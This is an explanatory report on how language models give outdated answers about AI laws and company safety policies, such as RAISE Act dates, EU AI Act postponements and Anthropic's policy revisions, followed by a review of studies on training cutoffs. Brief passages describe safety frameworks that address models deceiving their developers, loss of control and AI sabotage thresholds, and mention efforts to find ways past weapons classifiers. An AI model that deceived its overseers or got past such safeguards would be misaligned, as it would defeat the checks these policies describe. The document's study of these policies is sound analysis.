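New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in two stages. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explained that lawmakers had already agreed to replace parts of the text in the new year. They introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Hochul had therefore signed the act three months before its terms were final. During that period, Alston & Bird wrote that New York had not yet released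 the final version.

Hochul wanted changes because the original version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the law closer to SB 53. The original covered models above 10^26 operations whose computing costs exceeded $100 million. The final version drops the cost test and adopts California's distinction between frontier developers and large ones, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Davis Polk notes that most of the burden falls on the large developers, which must publish and follow safety frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely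 with California*.

New York's RAISE Act does not fully match California's SB 53. It gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, so regulations could add detail that the statute lacks. A model that knows SB 53 well and assumes RAISE is similar would get the thresholds right but would probably name the wrong regulator.

Sources also give different start dates for the law. The law firms that describe the final version give 1 January 2027, while JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives 1 July 2027. *New York's RAISE Act*, from the anonymous site Know The Tech, has "Now in Effect" in its headline but gives the January date in the text, so someone who reads only the headline will confuse signing with entry into force.

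A model can learn a law's start date before the law takes effect. For example, a model trained on text up to April 2026 could have learned that RAISE begins on 1 January 2027. When asked in February 2027 whether the law is in force, it can answer correctly if it has the current date and the start date hasn't changed. Without the current date, it may still describe the law as not yet in force.

Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026. If a model's training text ends in spring 2026, that text can describe SB 315 only as a bill.

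Colorado's AI Act deals mainly with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as those about jobs, loans and housing, and its main duties don't depend on how much computing power went into a model. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 with a start date of 1 February 2026. In a special session in August 2025, the legislature moved the start to 30 June 2026. The legislature has held another regular session since then, so an answer key should take the law's current status from Colorado's 2026 session laws and should not give either date as current until someone has checked it.

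### Federal orders and their effect on state laws

Presidents can replace executive orders faster than legislatures can replace statutes. President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Order 14179, which told agencies to remove regulatory barriers to AI. A model that attributes the revocation to Order 14179 is wrong about the document, though right about the month and policy.

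Later orders added to this policy. On 11 December 2025, Trump directed agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". A June 2026 order on frontier models set up voluntary early access for the government, and the "Super Intelligence" order in September changed the terminology. A model that describes federal policy as it stood in early 2025 would be correct about the revocation but would omit these later orders.

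The December order is the most likely to lead to false statements about state law. It orders challenges to state laws, but a law stays in place unless a challenge to it succeeds. Hochul signed RAISE eight days after the order, and SB 53 took effect three weeks after it. The claim "Trump's executive order struck down California's AI law" is therefore false, though it may seem plausible to someone who knows only that the order exists.

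Congress could override state AI laws, which the order could not do. SB 53 contains a clause under which it does not apply where federal law preempts it, meaning takes priority over it. A federal statute could therefore remove some or all of SB 53's duties without changing the text in California's code. In April 2026 the administration was promoting federal legislation to replace the patchwork of state laws. In September McNerney was still defending SB 813 by arguing that Washington was unable or unwilling to assess AI's safety risks. An answer key for any state law should record when its compiler last checked for a federal statute, since the state's page may not mention one.

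### The EU AI Act's moving timetable

The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but hardly any of its duties applied that day. The original text phased them in over three years. An amending law known as the Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
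| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act has been in force since 2024, but a company can learn very little from that about what it must do. Providers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, have had legal duties since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2026. A language model trained during that year may still describe the Commission as unable to fine providers, and a provider that believed it would underestimate its legal risk.

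On high-risk systems, the same model would make the opposite error and give companies too early a deadline. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, so the training data of a model trained in early 2026 may describe it only as a proposal. The Omnibus came into force only days before the first high-risk deadline, so almost everything written about the Act until then gave August 2026 as the binding date.

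Telling the model today's date does not solve this problem, although it would help with the RAISE Act. A model that learned the original timetable and is told it is December 2026 can conclude that the high-risk duties have applied since August. That conclusion follows from what the model knows, but it is wrong because legislators changed the timetable after the model's training data ended.

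## Published record: company safety policies

A company can change its safety policy without going through a legislative process or giving the policy a new title. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy under the same name since September 2023. No published study appears to have tested language models on company safety policies. The nearest evidence comes from tests on other documents that have been revised.

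### What a frontier safety policy contains

Each policy sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer's existing precautions would no longer be enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026 and apparently the latest version, has four. A model crosses the lower of the two weapons thresholds if it could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. The higher one covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new kind. The other two thresholds cover AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage, and systems that could automate or greatly speed up research, especially AI research.

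Each threshold requires safeguards. At the lowest weapons threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and security controls. It calls these its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections.

The policy lists Anthropic's plans alongside a column of more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own. For new kinds of weapons, that column recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", a demanding standard from the research organisation RAND. At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses. A language model that presents the RAND standard as Anthropic's commitment is using the right version of the policy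 but mistaking an industry recommendation for a company plan.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risks are acceptable. The company explains these decisions in a Risk Report every three to six months and shares them with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. Both must approve the report if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the same dangers anyway.

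The same two officers propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic has promised to publish each new version by its effective date and to log the changes, but nobody outside the company's own structure has to agree to them. Anthropic addresses the definitions in California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so the framework that the law requires may be a different document from the Responsible Scaling Policy.

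### Anthropic's nine versions

The change log in version 3.4 and the web page on which Anthropic lists its versions agree on the dates.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Original policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Separated capability thresholds from the safeguards they require; added a threshold for AI research; lengthened the testing interval |
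| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a weapons threshold for help to state programmes; split the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrote the policy and withdrew the general pledge to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
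| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new kinds of weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again; limited who must see complete Risk Reports |

Even a small revision to a policy can make a model's answer outdated. In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed one footnote, which narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Version 2.1 had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. A model that had learned only version 2.1 would describe nearly everything in 2.2 correctly, but would overstate Anthropic's protection against its own staff.

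In version 2.0, Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six. It argued that the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. That may well be right, but the change is harder to judge because Anthropic relaxed the rule shortly after finishing one round three days late. An answer based on the first version about how often Anthropic tests its models would have been out of date within 13 months.

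Some of Anthropic's plans now change without a new version of its policy. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has kept its detailed goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives the goals it has completed or changed. One goal was to find ways past its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. The target date was 1 January 2027. Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October 2026 and removed it from the roadmap 13 days later, but version 3.4 of the policy still lists a similar aim among the things Anthropic "will" do. Someone who relied on the latest policy alone could report finished work as a future plan.

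### The pledge to pause, and what replaced it

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, explains in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's original policy included a promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The last version before the v3.0 rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), still included the promise. It describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

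Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay only in certain circumstances that depend on its competitors. Both promises concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic promises to match their precautions and to delay until it has. Neither promise applies if, for example, three companies are close to such a model and one of them is careless. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases, but it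 has not committed to doing so.

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It says the earlier policy required it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It argued that if it stopped development while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would determine the pace of development, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic also considered fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, so its recommendations now describe what a developer should be able to argue about safety.

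Anthropic (2026) presented the version 3.0 rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Some of the additions fit that description. Anthropic must now publish regular Risk Reports, and it must obtain an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions.

One objection is that the new promise can lapse when rivals are pressing ahead, which is when a promise to pause matters most. Another is that Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a lead and whether its competitors' safeguards are strong. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a similar complaint about a later delay, noting that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original start date and the new one. It still accepts that something was postponed, because a false statement in a share prospectus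 carries legal risk. The newsletter had earlier dismissed a conditional slowdown pledge by Anthropic as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because some rival would always refuse.

If Anthropic would have kept its old pledge even after a rival pulled ahead, the public lost a real safeguard, but if it would have dropped the pledge at that point, the new text is just a more honest account of its intentions. The published record doesn't show which is true because, by Anthropic's own account, the pledge was never tested in that way.

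Anthropic's later delay of a training run shows how easily a language model could confuse a company's conduct with its policy. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), argued for slowing AI development but still rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company postponed the main training run of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research on the capabilities of the next one. Amodei hopes to formalise such steps over time, but version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy contains neither. A model that says the policy requires a 14-day wait is therefore fabricating a requirement for now, although that answer could become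 correct.

### A threshold that kept its name and changed its meaning

Anthropic has repeatedly changed its definition of the threshold for automated AI research, so whether it has reached the threshold may depend on the version of the policy. Version 2.0 had a single threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. Version 2.1 split it into the ability to automate entry-level research and the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. In version 3.0, Anthropic described compressing two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Readers pointed out that "progress" could refer to either the capabilities of AI systems or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic specified capabilities in version 3.1.

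Version 3.4 gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would have without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest sustained rate seen without such help. For the second, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

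Doubling the rate here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Progress multiplies from year to year, so two normal years bring a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. A company that achieved a factor of 18 in one year would be well short of the threshold, even though 18 is twice the figure for a normal year.

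In the July revision, Anthropic also excluded cases where overall progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI tools. These do not count as crossing the threshold, because the trend might just continue instead of accelerating. A model that knows only version 3.3 could therefore apply the wrong test even if its evidence is correct. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on policy changes since the previous report, which can help a tester find such revisions.

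These details matter because the measured acceleration was close to the threshold. Anthropic's August report put it at "less than a factor of 2" (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). METR, a non-profit evaluator with access to the full report, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

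On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared in an amended share prospectus that it had met its AI research threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current ones. A day earlier, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. But the statement "Anthropic has not met its AI research threshold" became false on 10 November, although the policy had not changed.

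It is unclear how this affects the promise to delay. That promise covers models Anthropic is about to develop as well as existing ones, so a forecast could trigger it, but only if no competitor is close behind. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" when it filed the amendment. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a report on where the company stood in relation to the policy. Even an answer written in mid-November may therefore soon need revision.

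### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework as a beta in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025 with a version of the same title. Both versions use the terms "high" and "critical", but as ratings for different things.

| | Beta, December 2023 | Version of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
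| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |
| What OpenAI rates | Risk, before and after safeguards | Capability, with a separate judgement of the safeguards |
| Condition for release | Medium or lower after safeguards | A model with high capability needs sufficient safeguards |
| Condition for further development | High or lower after safeguards | A model with critical capability needs safeguards during development too |

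The beta barred OpenAI from releasing a model that still rated "high" after safeguards, but the 2025 version allows it to release a model with high capability if it judges that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. A language model that applied the old rule to a recent announcement of a "high" rating would produce the false conclusion that OpenAI had broken its own policy.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and left it to its other rules on how people may use its models and how the models should behave. It moved nuclear and radiological threats, along with some kinds of autonomy, to a list of research categories that don't trigger the same formal requirements. Ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

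In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its rules again. It is unclear whether it has published the new text, so anyone writing an answer key should treat the April 2025 version as the last confirmed one and check OpenAI's website before calling it current.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It defined "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A model that reaches one of these levels could pose a heightened risk without extra safeguards. Version 2, in February 2025, recommended how strictly to guard a model's weights at each level and added an approach to models that might deliberately deceive their developers. In September 2025, version 3 added a level for harmful manipulation and extended the sections on misaligned models.

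Google added manipulation to its safety policy five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. A language model that generalised from OpenAI's decision to the whole industry would be wrong about Google. The first three versions of Google's policy appeared nine and seven months apart, and more than a year has passed since the third. There may be a later version, and anyone compiling an answer key would need to check.

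Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent and asks whether a model would uniquely enable one of them. It says it will stop developing a model at the "critical" level and will not release one at the "high" level until safeguards have lowered the risk. A "high" rating rules out release under Meta's policy, as it did under the beta version of OpenAI's policy but not under the 2025 version, so an answer that gives the level is of little use unless it also names the company and the version.

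Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft risk management framework in February 2025 and a fuller version that August. The framework addressed malicious use and loss of control, and defined some of its limits as scores on particular tests. A model's answer could give the right title and year but still describe the draft. Meta and xAI may have revised their policies since, so these 2025 texts are reliable for questions about that year but need checking for questions about current policy.

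### One question under two versions

The left-hand column below gives an illustrative answer to the question "Will Anthropic pause if its safeguards aren't good enough?" The answer would have been correct in January 2026, under version 2.2. The right-hand column compares each sentence with version 3.0, which took effect the next month.

| Answer under version 2.2 | Status under version 3.0 |
|---|---|
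| "Anthropic has a voluntary policy called the Responsible Scaling Policy." | Still true |
| "It has promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable." | False, because Anthropic no longer makes this promise in general |
| "If the safeguards aren't ready, it must therefore pause." | False as a general rule |
| "Models that cross higher thresholds will need a higher AI Safety Level." | False, because Anthropic now uses the levels only for safeguards it already has |
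| "The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust." | Still true |

A correct answer under version 3.0 would be: "Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases. The first is when it has a clear lead and can't yet show that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them. In other cases it may pause, but it has not promised to." The last sentence of that answer was already true under 3.0, but Anthropic didn't state it clearly until 3.1.

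Three of the five original sentences, the ones that answer the question, are now false. The first and last still match the latest policy, which might lead a reader to trust the rest. A model that learned of the rewrite from reports that Anthropic had "dropped its pause pledge" might make the opposite mistake and answer with a plain no, ignoring the two promises that remain.

### Why versions are harder than names

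A knowledgeable reader can tell how old a model's information is when the model calls the US testing body the AI Safety Institute, but not when it mentions the "Responsible Scaling Policy". The policy's version number would help, but people often leave it out, and passages quoted from the middle of the document seldom include it.

Old versions of a safety policy look as official as the current one. Anthropic's website hosts *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), whose opening sentence, including its pledge, is identical to that of version 2.2. It also hosts *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which have the same section headings. Anthropic is right to keep old versions online, because otherwise nobody could check claims about past policies. But a search engine may return any of these versions, and all of them are out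 of date, because a copy of Anthropic's version list from 26 May 2026 gives 3.3 as the latest.

The old promise still appears in the newest document, version 3.4. The change log at the end accurately describes the 2024 update as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. A model that quotes this line without its date would give an outdated answer supported by a genuine quotation from the current policy. A tester who marks answers by searching the latest text for matching words would pass it.

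People have also had longer to write about Anthropic's old pledge. It was in force for 29 months, from September 2023 to February 2026, while version 3.0 and its revisions have been in force for about nine. Journalists, researchers and rival companies discussed the original as the first of its kind. Nobody appears to have counted the pages about each version, but the training data of a model trained in late 2026 probably contains far more about the old pledge than about the conditions that replaced it.

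## Studies of training data and model internals

A language model may give an older fact even when its training data includes the newer one. Researchers have looked for the reasons in the training text, in the dates at which models' accuracy falls, and in the numbers models compute internally as they answer. Their studies use Wikipedia articles, news events, politicians, sports coaches and verb tenses, and none concerns AI institutions, laws or company policies. They can therefore help explain how outdated answers about AI governance arise, but not how common they are.

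### Old text in new data

Cheng, Marone and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University introduced the idea of an effective cutoff in *Dated Data* (2024). They defined it separately for each source a model learns from, as the date of the version of that source that fits the model best. To find it for Wikipedia, they collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most heavily edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on every month's versions.

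Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a passage of N tokens (words or parts of words), it is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. Models predict text better if it resembles their training data, so the monthly version of Wikipedia with the lowest average perplexity is the one that most resembles what the model learned.

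The method gave the expected date for models trained only on the Pile, a public dataset that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia. Their perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia text from that month. RedPajama's training data included a March 2023 copy, but the model's perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

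Much of this old text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A crawl from 2023 contains versions of Wikipedia articles from as far back as 2016, some of them copies on other websites. The developers of the FalconRW model excluded Wikipedia's own site from its training data, but the data still contained copies from other sites, so the model best fitted versions of Wikipedia from around January 2020.

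Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software misses many of them. FalconRW's data included two versions of the Wikipedia article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their reference numbers, and RedPajama's data had ten copies of the article on the actor Adam Sandler. A comparison of two versions of the model Pythia suggests that such repetition affects which date's text a model fits best. Pythia's training data, the Pile, deliberately includes the March 2020 Wikipedia three times. The version of Pythia trained without these repeats had no sharp minimum at March 2020 and best fitted text from an earlier date.

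RedPajama's effective cutoff of mid-2019 means that, on average, the model predicted older wording better than newer wording, which could lead it to give an older fact instead of a newer one. An effective cutoff in this sense is not the date of the latest material a model learned from, which for RedPajama included the 2023 copy of Wikipedia.

The models in *Dated Data* are old, and developers may now clean their data better. But *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to later models and found early dates for some of them. Llama 3.1 8B, with training data up to December 2023, best fitted the May 2019 version of Wikipedia. Pages about AI rules probably accumulate in the same way, since other sites reprint government notices and law-firm briefings and seldom correct the reprints after a rename or a postponement.

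### Finding the cutoff from questions about the news

Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, which companies often withhold. Pęzik and colleagues avoided this problem in LLMLagBench by asking models about dated events. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a DeepSeek model draft about 8,400 questions from them. They then selected by hand the 1,713 questions whose answers would have been hard to predict before the news broke, about seven for each week.

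The DeepSeek model also graded the answers, from 0 for no overlap with the reference answer to 2 for full agreement. On a sample of 500 questions, its grades agreed well with those of two people (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81 and 0.83). An algorithm called PELT then divided each model's scores, in date order, into periods with different averages. PELT adds a division only when the closer fit to the scores outweighs a penalty, so it doesn't mark every week of low scores as a cutoff. A date when the average falls may mark the end of the training data.

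The researchers tested 35 models, the newest from mid-2025. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Drops in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | January 2023, March 2024 |
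| GPT-OSS-120B | Mid-2024 | September 2023 |

The stated cutoff dates for GPT-4o and Grok-4 match the measured drops in accuracy well. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell many months before its stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. If its knowledge of AI governance followed the same pattern, the model would know less about SB 1047 and the founding of the UK and US institutes, which date from the middle period, than about earlier events.

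Pęzik and colleagues suggest that two drops may correspond to two phases of training. This is doubtful for the drop in February 2023, because in their results eleven models from nine companies had their first drop on either 19 or 26 February, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a phase of data collection within a week of each other. The questions may have become harder from that point, or a source that all the companies used may have begun to contain less material.

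The grading may also hide outdated answers. In the researchers' example, a model asked about the death of the boxer George Foreman in March 2025 might receive a high score for replying that he is still alive, because the reply is reasonable given its training data. The algorithm can still find a large drop, but this grading makes the benchmark a poor guide to how often models give outdated answers.

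A drop can also occur because a model was trained to refuse questions, rather than because it lacks knowledge. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, asked GPT-4o when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When a system prompt said that the model's cutoff was November 2023, a month later than its stated cutoff, the model gave the correct date of 15 November. The researchers caution that this could have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October.

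Effective cutoffs can also be later than stated ones. Paleka and colleagues point out that a stated cutoff may cover only the main body of training text, while preference data collected later contains some newer facts. Developers can also put recent facts in the system prompt. Anthropic's prompt for a Claude model with a November 2024 cutoff reportedly said that Donald Trump had been inaugurated in January 2025. An assistant could therefore name the president correctly while giving information about his AI policy that is years out of date.

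### Fifteen months of one name, two months of the next

The UK institute was called the AI Safety Institute for about 15 months before it was renamed. As an illustration that does not use real page counts, suppose people published the same number of pages about the institute every month, and a model's training data ends two months after the change. The new name would appear on 2 of every 17 pages, or about 12%, and the old name would be 7.5 times as common.

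This assumes that the publication rate stayed constant, that every writer began using the new name on the day it changed, that old and new pages were copied equally often, and that the developer gave every page the same weight. Changing any one of these assumptions changes the ratio.

| Assumption changed | Pages with old name : new name |
|---|---|
| None | 15r : 2r (7.5 to 1) |
| A quarter of the pages from the last two months still use the old name | 15.5r : 1.5r (about 10 to 1) |
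| Pages from the last two months have had time to gather only half as many copies | 15r : r (15 to 1) |
| The developer includes pages from the last two months three times | 15r : 6r (2.5 to 1) |

The US body's latest name is at a greater disadvantage. By early December 2026, the body had been called the US AI Safety Institute for about 19 months, CAISI for 16 and CAISSI for two. Under the original assumptions, CAISSI would appear on 2/37 of the pages, or about 5%.

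These figures describe training data and can't be converted directly into error rates. A model whose training data contains the old name 7.5 times as often as the new one will not necessarily give the old name 88% of the time. One article with the phrase "the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute" may teach a model more about the change than many pages that use only one of the names. A renaming tends to produce many such articles at once.

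The order of training matters too. Van Adrichem and colleagues studied OLMo2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. OLMo2 is trained first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. The researchers estimated the "current year" implied by each model's choice of verb tense, using a method explained below. Between the end of the first stage and the end of the second, the estimate rose from 2021 to 2023 for the smaller of two models and from 2022 to 2024 for the larger. Counts of years and tenses in the training text also implied a later year for the second collection than for the first. A small amount of recent text near the end of training can therefore have more influence than its share of the total suggests, so a developer could probably use such text to offset much of the old name's advantage.

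### A probe for facts that have changed

Elbadry and colleagues looked for traces of outdated knowledge inside models. They asked six models 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as who headed a government or coached a team in a given year between 2010 and 2026. The models were Llama-2, Mistral, Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5 and two sizes of Gemma-2. They had between 2 and 9 billion weights, and their cutoffs ranged from September 2022 to June 2024.

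As a model processes a question, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A *linear probe* is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained a probe for each model to distinguish facts that had changed since the model's cutoff from facts that hadn't. They tested each probe on facts that were not in its training data.

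They report the results as AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen changed fact higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probes scored between 0.83 and 0.95, depending on the model. On the same task, detectors based on a model's confidence or on general signs of truthfulness averaged between 0.49 and 0.57 across the six models.

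The comparison favours the probe, because the researchers trained it on examples of changed facts, while most of the other detectors were designed to find other things. When they trained a standard truthfulness detector on the same examples, its average rose from 0.53 to 0.82, so other methods can also use this information when trained to find it.

It is less clear what that information is. A model can't contain news of an event that happened after its training, so the probe must rely on something else. It may use the year in the question, since a fact is more likely to have changed by 2026 than by 2023. Elbadry and colleagues tried to prevent this by using only questions about years after the model's cutoff, which reduced the scores by 0.07 on average. But even among those years, more facts will have changed by the last ones than by the first, so the year could still help the probe.

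They also gave pairs of models with different cutoffs the same questions about facts that had changed between the two cutoffs. In at least 97.5% of comparisons, the model with the earlier cutoff had the higher probe score. They conclude that the probe detects each model's own state of knowledge. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff, so the two probes could have learned to treat the same year or name differently.

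Another experiment suggests that the models make little use of this signal. Removing it from the activations changed none of Llama-2's 300 test answers and fewer than 10% of the answers of three other models. Amplifying it made the outdated answer less likely in all five models tested, while the current holder's name stayed about as likely or became more likely. Elbadry and colleagues interpret the signal as a measure of how strongly rival names compete during recall. Such a measure could be useful for an institution with two or three names, but nobody appears to have tried it.

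### Whether low confidence gives an outdated answer away

Elbadry and colleagues go further and claim that methods based on confidence cannot detect changed facts at all. They argue that the direction in the activations that indicates a changed fact is almost at right angles to the directions that indicate correctness and uncertainty. The cosine of the angle, which is 0 for a right angle, was never above 0.14. But randomly chosen directions are also nearly at right angles in spaces with thousands of dimensions, so this figure alone is weak evidence. The researchers therefore ran other tests, and found that removing the correctness and uncertainty directions left the probe's score almost unchanged. However, the difference between the average activations for changed and unchanged facts overlapped with uncertainty in every model, with a cosine of up to 0.60.

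Their own measurements of confidence also contradict the strongest version of the claim. They used *entropy*, −Σ p ln p over the possible next tokens, which is low when one token is much more likely than the rest. Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for stale recall (names already out of date at the cutoff) and 2.93 for fabricated names, so the models were less confident, on average, when they gave these outdated answers than when they were right.

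A warning based on entropy would miss many outdated answers. With the threshold at the 80th percentile, it missed 55% of them, though the 45% it caught is more than twice the 20% expected if entropy were unrelated to staleness. About 31% of the outdated answers were more confident than the median correct answer. Asking the model again doesn't help much either, because it tends to repeat the same outdated name, and detectors based on inconsistency count repetition as a sign of reliability.

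These results are compatible with the near-chance scores because the two tests measure different things. The detectors had to separate changed facts from unchanged ones, and the models were often wrong about both. Llama-2 gave 1,611 wrong answers of one kind about unchanged facts, compared with 279 correct ones. Low confidence on those questions makes unchanged facts look like changed ones. For a user who wants to know whether a particular answer is outdated or correct, low confidence is a useful warning, but high confidence is not a reason to trust the answer.

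Some of the evidence comes from few cases. Qwen-2.5 produced only 18 cases of stale recall, and Llama-2 produced the most, with 190. The models are also small and old by current standards, and Elbadry and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings hold for the largest ones. A probe trained on four relations, such as who coaches a team, may not recognise a changed deadline in the EU AI Act. Using a probe also requires access to a model's activations, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

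### Stating one year and writing from another

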